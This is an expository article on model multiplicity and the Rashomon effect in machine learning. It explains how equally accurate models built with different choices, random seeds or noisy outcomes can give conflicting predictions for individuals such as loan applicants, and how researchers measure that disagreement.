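# Model multiplicity: how choices and chance in model building change individual predictions

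## Why many models predict equally well

Model multiplicity occurs when several models perform about equally well on the same prediction task but differ in other ways. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models to predict whether a person will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill again or reoffend, and they often base a decision about that person on the prediction. Two models can perform equally well overall and still give opposite predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

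Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because its model predicts that she will default. From the same records, the lender could have built an equally accurate model that predicts she will repay. The lender therefore cannot defend its model as the more accurate one, and Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) ask in *Model Multiplicity* why she must be subject to the model that counts against her.

### From a question to a decision

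A model here is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. These facts are called features, and they might include income, existing debt and years at the current address. Developers run a program that adjusts the rule until it fits the training data, which are records of past cases and their outcomes. The pipeline is the whole sequence of steps from a prediction problem and raw data to a working model.

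A lender building a model first chooses a target, the outcome to predict. Creditworthiness isn't recorded directly, so the lender has to pick a measurable stand-in, such as a payment more than ninety days late within two years. Black and colleagues' account treats the target as already chosen, since models that predict different things are hard to call equally good at one task.

Next, the lender decides which years of lending to include, what to do with applications that have no income on record, and which features the model should use. The lender then uses most of the records as training data and keeps the rest, the test data, out of training to check the finished model on unfamiliar cases. Without that check, a model that had only memorised past borrowers would look excellent. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model predicts correctly. It is only an estimate, because nobody can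 try a model on every possible applicant.

The lender also needs a model class, meaning a family of rules. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network passes the features through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Each class has its own settings, such as the maximum number of questions a tree may contain.

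Training often involves chance too. A neural network typically starts from random weights and takes in the training cases in random order. Both come from a random-number generator, and the number that starts it is called the random seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the cases and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Changing any one seed produced a different model, even with the same data and settings.

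The last choice is the decision threshold. Many models return a score, such as a 31% chance of default, and the lender must decide how high a score is too high. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) separates disagreement in scores from disagreement in decisions. With a threshold of 30%, scores of 29% and 31% lead to opposite decisions even though they are almost the same, while scores of 5% and 25% both lead to a loan.

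Black and colleagues treat every decision after the choice of target as one the developer could have made differently and might still have ended with a model of similar accuracy. Ten steps with two reasonable options each give 1,024 pipelines, even with the random seed fixed. Developers do not weigh all of these options. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) observe that developers make some choices for a purpose and others out of habit, because a method is popular or convenient. Their clearest example of an arbitrary choice is the seed, because its effect becomes visible only after training.

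### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His simplest example is an analyst with thirty candidate variables who wants the best linear equation that uses only five. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so analysts who found different equations would draw quite different conclusions about what drives the outcome.

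He had seen the same thing with decision trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman worried that when a statistician infers nature's mechanism from one well-fitting equation, the explanation may be an accident of which equation was chosen. Later work has confirmed that many models can fit about equally well, on a scale he could not have computed. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) points out that researchers can now list every good decision tree of limited size for some datasets. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) reports more than 1,000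 small trees within 1% of the best performance on a set of criminal records often used to study predictions of reoffending. Breiman also thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin disagrees, arguing that where many good models exist, some of them are likely to be simple, and that simple models do match complicated ones for most noisy data in tables.

Noise is a large part of the reason so many models predict equally well. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one later loses her job and defaults while the other repays. No model that works from the files alone can be right about both. Some error is therefore unavoidable, and Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) note in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that different models can in principle make errors about different people. Rudin contrasts this with recognising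 objects in photographs, where a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair and better methods can be far more accurate. When her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s, elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression.

Limited data make models even harder to compare. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so another model that gets 79% right may be just as good or better.

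A single best predictor may still exist in theory. Black and colleagues prove that models' predictions must converge as their error approaches the lowest possible, provided that each case is more predictable than a coin flip. They argue that real models stay far enough from that limit for many of their predictions to differ.

### How close counts as equal

To study the tied models together, researchers collect them in a Rashomon set: all models whose performance is within a stated tolerance of the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the standard definition, which in common notation reads:

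R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the model class, f is any model in F, and ε is the tolerance. L(f) is the model's loss, an average penalty for its errors on a given dataset, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, the set contains every model whose accuracy is at least the best accuracy minus ε. For example, if the best accuracy is 80% and ε is 0.02, the set contains every model with an accuracy of at least 78%.

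The definition varies. Semenova and colleagues measure loss on the training data, while Apicella and colleagues use test data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure loss relative to a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. For a neural network nobody can list the full set, so researchers train a pool of models and keep those with low enough loss. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that even if every model in the pool gives the same prediction for a person, a model that nobody trained might give a different one.

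Researchers choose the value of ε. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drop in accuracy of 1–3% as typical, and Apicella and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed 10 points. Their best model for predicting whether a person has a job was right 77.6% of the time, so a model at 67.6% would also have qualified. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) admitted any model whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which gave 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. The same rule can admit a larger share of one type of model than of another. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a requirement of at least 95% of the best model's performance admitted all 100 tree-based models but only 32 of 116 neural networks.

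*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions two ways to justify a tolerance. The practical way is to ask how much performance the user would willingly give up, and the statistical way is to ask how large a gap must be to be detectable in the data. One difficulty with the statistical way, explained in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), is that the lowest achievable loss is unknown and can only be approximated from a finite dataset. More test data narrow the uncertainty and justify a smaller ε. With 100,000 test cases instead of 1,000, the margin of 2.5 points shrinks to 0.25 points. The two ways can lead to different tolerances. A bank with millions of loans may care about a half-point difference that is too small to detect with its test data, and a hospital may gladly give up two points for a model that its doctors can read.

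If the model that would have accepted a refused applicant is ten points less accurate than the one the lender used, the lender has an obvious defence. Her complaint is strong only under a tight tolerance, so reports of "equally good" models need to be read with the tolerance in mind. On a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO, Parikh reports scores of 0.801 for logistic regression, 0.792 for a neural network and 0.757 for a random forest, which combines many trees. The metric runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking of applicants. Parikh calls the three models comparable, but a tolerance of 0.03 would exclude the random forest.

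Model builders also choose the metric. Accuracy counts every mistake alike. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers would repay. A model that approves everyone is 80% accurate, and so is a model that refuses ten of the twenty defaulters and ten people who would have repaid. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would prefer the second model. The law does not always determine which metric to use. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems and refers to accuracy metrics in the plural without naming any.

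In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) object to defining sets of models by accuracy alone, because developers may also have to meet fairness standards. They put two models in the same set only if the models are close on every metric, with a separate tolerance for each metric. Each added requirement can shrink the set, leaving an applicant fewer alternative models to point to.

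### Ten applicants and three models

Models with the same accuracy can disagree about many people. In an invented example, a lender knows which of ten borrowers repaid and tests three models on their original applications. Each model is wrong about two people, and no two models are wrong about the same person, so any two models disagree about four of the ten.

| Applicant | Group | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
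|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Repaid | **Refuse** | Approve | Approve |
| B | First | Defaulted | **Approve** | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | First | Repaid | Approve | **Refuse** | Approve |
| D | First | Defaulted | Refuse | **Approve** | Refuse |
| E | First | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| F | Second | Repaid | Approve | Approve | **Refuse** |
| G | Second | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | **Approve** |
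| H | Second | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| I | Second | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| J | Second | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Bold type marks the mistakes. All three models are 80% accurate, so they belong to the same Rashomon set even with a tolerance of zero. Yet six of the ten applicants (A, B, C, D, F and G) get conflicting predictions. The other four would get the same prediction whichever model the lender picked.

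Three such models can disagree on at most six files. They make six mistakes in total, and because there are only two possible answers, they can disagree on a file only when at least one of them is wrong. Real models share many of their mistakes, because a misleading file tends to cause errors in all of them, so they disagree on fewer files.

### Individuals and groups

Black and colleagues separate the effects of multiplicity on individuals from its aggregate effects, which are differences in a model's overall properties, such as how often it selects people from each demographic group. Individual effects often don't show up in aggregate figures. In the table, each model approves six applicants, three from each group. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 leaves approvals, accuracy and the number of wrongful refusals unchanged in both groups, but A and D gain a loan and B and C lose one.

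Sometimes accuracy within each group also differs between models. Models 1 and 2 make both of their mistakes in the first group, where they classify only three of the five people correctly. Model 3 makes both of its mistakes in the second group. The lender could therefore shift errors from one group to the other by switching models, without losing overall accuracy, and it might do so unknowingly if it checked only that figure. Black and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because a developer who checks accuracy by group can search among equally accurate models for one with smaller disparities.

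Such a search may do nothing for A, who repaid her loan and whom Model 1 would have refused. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues argue that such arbitrariness can seem minor on average but be severe for the person it affects. Their main concern is hiring. A job seeker whose predictions change from one good model to another cannot use past results to work out which applications deserve the most effort, whereas a competitor with stable predictions can.

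## Which differences come from choices and which remain

A lender's model may refuse an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved. The other model may use a feature that the lender chose to leave out, and the applicant can then ask why the lender made that choice. But the two models may share the same records, features and settings and differ only in their random seed. The lender can then explain what happened, but can't give a reason for using one seed rather than the other.

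In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between differences that come from the developer's choices and differences that remain once those choices are settled. The choices are how to formulate the problem, which features and training data to use, and which class of model to use. Black and colleagues leave out problem formulation because they take the target as given. Differences can remain because the data are noisy, for instance when the recorded outcomes were human decisions that could have gone the other way. They can also remain because the data contain too little information for a model to learn a pattern that carries over to new cases, or because training involves chance, such as random starting weights.

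Procedural sources of multiplicity are choices made by the people who build the model. Irreducible sources are whatever still makes predictions vary once those people have made their choices. These sources are irreducible only for a given pipeline and the data at hand. A lender can shrink the variation by buying more records or by averaging fifty neural networks instead of using one, but doing so changes the data or the pipeline.

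### Three meanings of "procedural"

Jain and colleagues call the effect of pipeline choices "procedural multiplicity". Black and colleagues use the same phrase for equally accurate models that differ in how they get from a person's file to a prediction. In their example, two credit models make identical predictions for everyone, but one model's decisions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. A woman whom both models refuse would have very different grounds for complaint depending on which model was used.

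Under Black's definition, predictive multiplicity is a special case of procedural multiplicity, because two models can disagree about an applicant only if they process files differently. Two networks trained with different seeds therefore show procedural multiplicity in this sense, even though their pipeline choices are the same. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) still uses the term this way, applying it to a random forest and a linear model that reach similar accuracy in different ways.

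Researchers who study uncertainty use "procedural" in a third way, which is nearly the reverse of Jain's. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) defines "procedural variability" as the variation from random starting weights and the order of training cases. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call the same thing "procedural uncertainty".

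| Who uses the word | What "procedural" covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Choices along the pipeline | Using a random forest instead of logistic regression |
| Black and colleagues | Differences in models' internals | Same predictions, but one model relies on gender |
| Jiménez and colleagues | Chance during training | Different starting weights |

### Is the random seed a choice?

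A developer must either set a random seed or accept the software's default, so Black and colleagues list seeds among the developer's decisions, next to features and model class. Frohnapfel and colleagues sort the sources of multiplicity by whether they alter the data or the model, and they group seeds with settings such as tree size. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) groups choices and chance together by defining a pipeline with a single input, a "random state", which includes the model's architecture, the training set and every random draw during training.

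Jain and colleagues treat the random seed as chance, which makes more sense if the question is what a lender can tell an applicant. People can argue about whether to use a feature before anyone trains a model, because income, for example, bears on repayment and a postcode may stand in for race. They have no such grounds for choosing seed 42 over seed 43, since neither number has anything to do with lending and nobody can tell in advance which applicants each one will help.

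A developer could train a hundred networks with different seeds and keep the one with the fewest errors. That would justify using the winning network only by justifying the selection rule, which is a pipeline choice. Another hundred seeds might have produced a different winner. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi add that picking among trained models risks overfitting, because the winner may have suited only the cases used to compare the models and may do no better than the rest on new ones.

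Developers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat a result. If the data and software also stay the same and any other sources of randomness are controlled, a lender can rebuild its model and an auditor can confirm that this model refused the applicant. That is useful evidence that nobody tampered with the decision. But a different seed would have been just as repeatable and might have produced a model that accepted her, so repeatability gives no reason to prefer one result over the other.

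Whether the choice of seed is "arbitrary" depends on the definition. Black and colleagues call a selection arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance. A developer who never looks at the default seed is selecting arbitrarily in their sense, even though the seed is used to generate random numbers. Jain and colleagues count a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision maker's purposes, so for them no model in the Rashomon set can be arbitrary. In the ordinary sense, the choice of seed is almost completely arbitrary, because no reason favours one seed over an equally good one.

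### Reasons, habits and accidents

Many pipeline choices have little more justification than the choice of random seed. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi distinguish intentional choices, made deliberately and with an understanding of their effect, from conventional choices, made out of habit or for lack of an alternative, and from arbitrary choices, such as the seed.

By their strict test, a developer who uses a ready-made model because it is the only one available has not made an intentional choice, even if she understands exactly what it will do. They also think few choices, if any, belong wholly to one class. Suppose a decision tree is limited to five questions in a row. One developer may have set that limit after tests showed that longer trees memorised the training data, another because it was the software's default, and a third because five was the first number that came to mind. All three use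 the same setting, but only the first could give a refused applicant much of a reason for it.

The classes therefore do not match the two sides of Jain's distinction. A procedural source can be intentional, conventional or arbitrary, and it can move from one class to another as knowledge improves. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues expect that research may eventually explain the effects of choices that developers now make out of habit. They do not expect this for the random seed, which they think no one can choose in an informed way.

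### Training data mix choice with luck

Model builders choose the source of their training data, but the particular people and outcomes in it are partly luck. For example, a lender may decide to train on loans made between 2018 and 2023, perhaps because older loans come from a different economy, but it did not decide who applied in those years or which borrowers then fell ill and missed payments.

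Retraining on the same records can't show how much a prediction depended on which records happened to be collected. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues note that collecting data is expensive, so developers often train many models on one dataset. If an accidental pattern in that dataset counts against an applicant, all of the models may learn it.

In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study the part of this luck that comes from data collection, above all from recorded outcomes. Suppose that people with a certain file repay 80% of the time. The lender's records show only whether each person repaid or defaulted, as if someone had tossed a weighted coin for each of them. Another round of tosses would have given the same people different outcomes, and the same training method would have produced a different model. In a small illustration, three rounds of tosses lead to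 three different dividing lines between the predicted classes, and the predicted class of four points depends on the round.

This can happen without a random seed. Logistic regression, fitted in the standard way, gives the same model every time a developer runs it on the same data. George and colleagues ask whether such a procedure resolves multiplicity or hides it, since the data already contain one random draw that nobody can repeat. For example, a bank cannot lend the same person the same money again under the same conditions to see whether she repays this time.

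They measure the effect with a quantity that they call regret. It is the variance of a person's predicted probability across models trained on redrawn outcomes. To estimate it, they:

1. train a model on the real outcomes and note the probability that it gives each person;
2. toss a weighted coin for each person, using that probability, to create a new set of outcomes;
3. train a new model on the invented outcomes and record its predictions;
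4. repeat the last two steps many times and compute how much each person's prediction varies.

The estimate is reliable only if the model in step 1 gives accurate probabilities. If that model gives everyone a probability of exactly 0 or 1, each person's coin always lands the same way, and the estimated regret is zero for everyone, whatever their true regret. Regret tends to be higher for people whose true probability is close to 50%, and for people with few similar cases in the data.

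George and colleagues' models need not belong to one Rashomon set, because the same procedure can produce a noticeably less accurate model after an unlucky round of outcomes. George and colleagues reply that if the procedure justified using one of these models, it justified using any of the others equally well. This fairly describes what the developer knew, but it gives a refused applicant a weaker complaint. She can say that the lender would have trusted the alternative model just as much, but no longer that it was just as accurate.

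### What more data could reduce

Writers on uncertainty also distinguish what can be reduced from what cannot. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

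Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide uncertainty differently from Jain. They classify noise in outcomes as aleatoric. They classify ignorance about the right model class, which is a matter of pipeline choice, as epistemic, along with the error that comes from having too few records. Epistemic uncertainty therefore appears on both sides of Jain's division, and much of what Jain counts as irreducible would be reducible under their definitions.

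Noise alone does not make models disagree. If applicants with a certain file repay exactly half the time, every perfect model of those files will give a 50% chance of repayment. Real models give 46% or 53% because each was trained on a limited number of noisy outcomes. With more records of the same kind, their estimates should converge if the training method is sound, but it will be no easier to tell which of these applicants will repay.

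*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) works this out for trees. A tree sorts people into groups called leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same probability, which is the share of past cases in that leaf that had the outcome. If the true rate is p and the leaf holds n past cases, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. With a true rate of 20%, the estimate is typically off by about four percentage points with 100 cases and two with 400. Cavus describes this variance as irreducible, but by the formula it shrinks towards zero as the number of cases in the leaf grows.

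Redrawn outcomes can also change the tree's splits, which moves people into different leaves. When Cavus redrew the outcomes 200 times for each of three banking datasets, this effect was between 7 and 15 times as large as the variation within leaves. It also disappears with enough data, but only if the method for growing trees converges to the true probabilities. A lender that only sets a larger minimum leaf size would be addressing the variation within leaves, which is the smaller effect.

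The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups which overlap on one feature may separate completely when the developer adds another, so what looked like pure chance was partly due to missing information. Adding the feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but usually raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms have too many meanings, and that the reducible part of uncertainty is well defined only once researchers specify how the training data arise.

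Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a sharper version of the point. Suppose a lender has only ever lent to homeowners, and renters either all repay or all default, depending on some fact about the local economy that leaves no trace in homeowners' records. The lender would learn nothing about renters from a million more homeowners' files, but a single loan to a renter would show whether they all repay or all default. Young therefore splits uncertainty into three parts: one that no data can remove, one that more of the same data can remove, and one that only data from elsewhere can remove. Real lenders face a milder form of this problem when they can't see how the people they refuse would have repaid.

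Young's results also show that, under some kinds of training, networks with different seeds come to agree completely about a case that the data don't settle, so their agreement should not be taken as evidence that the data settle it. Under other kinds, their disagreement is mostly noise left over from the starting weights, and a training setting controls the size of that noise. The amount of variation that remains can therefore depend on a value the developer chose.

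Too little information and random seeds, which Jain lists separately, are also connected. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data, even with the same training data and model specification. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation x + y = 10. When the data don't determine which of these models the pipeline returns, the seed often does. D'Amour and colleagues tested pipelines for images, medical scans, language and health records. In every area, models that did equally well on ordinary test data, some of them differing only in their seed, behaved differently when tested on subgroups or unfamiliar conditions.

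In later work, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) tried to measure how much of the uncertainty in predictions is due to the seed and how much to the sample. They used two collections of everyday photographs, a set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles. To imitate collecting new data, they used a form of bootstrap that gives the training cases random weights, and they trained several networks with different seeds on each weighted version. On average, the uncertainty due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty due to the seeds. They conclude that a developer may gain more from averaging more networks than from collecting more data.

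That advice may not apply to a lender that uses logistic regression, which has no seed to average over. The method may also miss some of the variation that comes from who happened to be sampled, because reweighting existing cases can't add kinds of people who were never in the sample. When Jiménez and colleagues compared bootstrapped networks with networks trained on separate datasets, the bootstrap understated the total variation.

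### Splitting the variation for one person

An older approach in statistics divides a model's error into three parts: noise, which no model can remove; bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions from many training runs; and variance, the amount by which predictions change from run to run. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi point out that variance usually describes how one training method responds to new data, whereas multiplicity also covers differences between methods but is limited to models good enough to use.

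Jiménez and colleagues further split the variance into a part from the data and a part from the seed. They also show why rerunning a pipeline cannot reveal its bias. In a simulation, they trained networks on data whose true curve was partly jagged, using a penalty that favours smooth curves. The networks agreed closely in the jagged region but were all wrong. A different pipeline might have disagreed with them.

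The same arithmetic can separate pipeline choices from everything else. In an invented case, a lender has two equally accurate pipelines and reruns each of them ten times, with a new seed and a new bootstrap sample each time. Pipeline A accepts a certain applicant in 9 of 10 reruns, and pipeline B accepts her in 3 of 10. If the lender is equally likely to use either pipeline, her overall chance of acceptance is 0.6. Counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, the variance of a decision with acceptance rate p is p(1 − p), which gives:

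- Total variance: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Variance within A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Variance within B: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- Average variance within the pipelines: (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15
- Variance between the pipelines: 0.3² = 0.09, since each pipeline's rate is 0.3 away from 0.6

The total of 0.24 is therefore the sum of 0.09 between the pipelines and 0.15 within them. The choice of pipeline accounts for 37.5% of the variation in this applicant's outcome, and the rest comes from seeds and samples. (It is a coincidence that the variance within A is also 0.09.)

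The probability that two randomly drawn models disagree about her is twice the variance, or 48%. It falls to 18% if the lender chooses pipeline A, but only to 42% if it chooses B. The choice of pipeline therefore affects both her odds of getting the loan and how much the decision still depends on chance.

These figures assume that 9 in 10 and 3 in 10 are exact rates. With only ten reruns each, two identical pipelines would often show somewhat different rates by chance, so a real study would need more reruns or a correction for this variation.

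The split also depends on which pipelines are on the list. Suppose the lender adds a pipeline C that accepts the applicant in 6 of 10 reruns, while the applicant and pipelines A and B stay the same. Her overall chance is still 0.6 and the total variance is still 0.24, but the variance between pipelines drops to 0.06 and the variance within them rises to 0.18.

With real data, the conflict rate can depend heavily on which models are compared. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) compared models that predict what type each of 6,000 developing cells will become. Among 24 versions of one algorithm, the models gave conflicting predictions for 3.8% of the cells. Adding one model that differed only in its seed raised the figure to 3.9%, though a single rerun is weak evidence about seeds in general. Adding twelve versions of a second algorithm to the original 24 raised it to 20.4%.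 Most of that increase came from the variety of the models rather than their number, because sets of 24 drawn from both algorithms still gave conflicting predictions for 17.3% of the cells. Across sets of only eight models, the conflict rate ranged from 0.7% to 20.3%, depending on which eight were drawn.

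## How much equally accurate models can disagree

For the lender with ten applicants and three models, a researcher could fairly report the disagreement as 60%, because the models conflict on six applicants, or as 40%, because any two models conflict on four. The researcher could also report 20%, the share of models in the minority, averaged across the applicants. Measures of disagreement can describe either one person or a whole dataset.

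### Measures for a person and for a dataset

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures for datasets. Both start from a baseline, the model that the developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one comparable model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single comparable model. With h0 for the baseline, S for the set of comparable models and n for the number of people:

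- Ambiguity = (number of people x for whom some h in S has h(x) ≠ h0(x)) / n
- Discrepancy = (largest number of people x, over all h in S, with h(x) ≠ h0(x)) / n

Suppose the lender's baseline is Model 1. Model 2 would change the predictions for A, B, C and D, and Model 3 would change those for A, B, F and G. Each switch affects four people, so the discrepancy is 40%. Six people would get a different prediction from at least one of the two models, so the ambiguity is 60%.

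Ambiguity counts a person in the same way whether one model in a hundred disagrees with the rest or fifty do, and it can only grow as researchers add models. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the models split. If n1 models predict repayment for a person and n0 predict default, her conflict ratio is:

c(x) = min(n0, n1) / (n0 + n1)

A conflict ratio of zero means that all the models agree, and 0.5 means they split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues define δ-ambiguity as the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen threshold δ. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary ambiguity.

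Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, count pairs of models instead. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models agree about a person. For K models it is:

SC(x) = 1 − 2·n0·n1 / (K(K − 1))

Applicant A gets one refusal and two approvals, so her self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 1 × 2)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. Cooper and colleagues designed the measure for models trained by the same method on different samples. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) applies it to any finite set of models.

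| Measure | Describes | Value in the ten-applicant example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict ratio | One person | 1/3 for A, B, C, D, F and G; 0 for the rest |
| Self-consistency | One person | 1/3 for the same six; 1 for the rest |
| Average self-consistency | A dataset | 0.6 |
| Ambiguity | A dataset | 60% |
| δ-ambiguity with δ = 0.4 | A dataset | 0% |
| Discrepancy | A dataset | 40% |

Self-consistency depends on the number of models as well as how they split. A two-to-one split gives 1/3 among three models but 5/9 in a very large set. For a large set, the formula becomes 1 − 2c(1 − c), where c is the conflict ratio, and *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses the same conversion. The lowest possible self-consistency in a large set is therefore 0.5 rather than 0.

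Neither of the measures for a person depends on her actual outcome. Cooper and colleagues point out that models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, if every model refuses a borrower who would have repaid, her conflict ratio is zero.

The measures also depend on how researchers assemble the models. Frohnapfel and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the labels of half the cases were effectively coin tosses, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5 for that half and zero for the other. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on a single sample, the trees agreed far too often about the coin-toss cases. A set of just 200 trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample (a random draw with replacement from the original data), came much closer to the truth.

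### Any two models

Suppose two models each get 20% of cases wrong, and only two predictions are possible. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates add up to 40%, so they can disagree on at most 40% of cases.

More exactly, let e be the share of people whom each model gets wrong, and s the share whom both get wrong. Each model is wrong alone about a share of e − s, so:

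disagreement = 2(e − s) ≤ 2e

Black and colleagues prove the limit of 2e for models with equal error. Marx and colleagues prove that the limit is 2e + ε for models whose errors differ by up to ε. In the ten-applicant example, no two models share a mistake, so s is zero and every pair reaches the 2e limit.

Marx and colleagues show how much equally accurate linear models can disagree, using a constructed dataset of 400 cases. The cases are split equally among the four corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. No straight line can separate the two labels. The best lines misclassify one corner, and there are four such lines, one for each corner. Each has an error rate of 25%, and any two disagree on 50% of cases. Ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree, is 100%. Two models with error rate e can disagree on at most 2e of cases,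 but ambiguity covers the whole set, so with K models it can reach K times e.

Real models may disagree far less than the limit allows. Marx and colleagues tested linear models on records from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts. Their best model for predicting rearrest was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases, so a model with an error rate one percentage point higher could in principle disagree with it on about 66% of them. They then searched for the linear model within that tolerance that disagreed with the best one most often, and found one that disagreed on about 17% of the cases.

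To measure ambiguity, they looked for the most accurate linear model that would reverse each person's prediction. A person counted as ambiguous if that model's error was within the tolerance, and 44% of people did. No single replacement model that they found would have changed more than about a sixth of the predictions, but different replacements changed different people's predictions. These figures come from a deliberate search for disagreement, and a developer who trains a second model in the ordinary way may see much less of it.

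### Average agreement in a larger set

Singh and Castillo extend the argument from pairs to any finite set of models. If r of K models are wrong about a person, each of them disagrees with each of the K − r models that are right, so r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs conflict. With three models, two pairs conflict if one or two models are wrong, and none conflict if all three are wrong.

The models' accuracy fixes the total number of mistakes but not whom they affect. A mistake adds most conflict when few other models make it, so average agreement is lowest when the mistakes fall as evenly as possible across people. To calculate this lowest value, let m be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, which is K times the average error, and let f be the part of m after the decimal point. Singh and Castillo prove that:

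average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [m(K − m) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

In the ten-applicant example there are three models with an error of 0.2, so m and f are both 0.6:

- m(K − m) = 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44
- f(1 − f) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- Lowest possible agreement = 1 − (1.44 − 0.24)/3 = 0.6

The observed average agreement is also 0.6, because the six mistakes fall on six different people. If Model 2 wrongly refused A instead of C, all three models would still be 80% accurate, so the bound would stay at 0.6. But two of the mistakes would fall on A, all three models would agree about C, and average agreement would rise to 0.67. It would be 1 if all the models were wrong about the same two people.

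Five models with an error of 20% can each be wrong about a different fifth of the applicants, but with more than five models, some errors must overlap. The formula gives a lowest possible agreement of 0.6 for two to five such models, 0.64 for ten, and close to 0.68 for a very large set.

A lender can calculate the bound before training any alternatives, using the largest error its tolerance allows. If its best model has an error of 20% and the tolerance is two points, three models from the Rashomon set must agree at least 56% of the time on average. This is the worst case, and real models tend to agree more often because they make many of the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo's models, which predict reoffending after prison in Catalonia, agreed far more often than the bound requires because their errors largely overlapped.

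### When disagreement equals error

Two models that each have an error of e can disagree about any share of cases from zero to 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that neural networks for recognising images tend to disagree about a share close to e. In one experiment they trained networks on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong about 33.7% of the test pictures on average, and two of them typically disagreed about 30.7%. Networks trained on separate data were wrong about 34.1% and disagreed about 35.4%.

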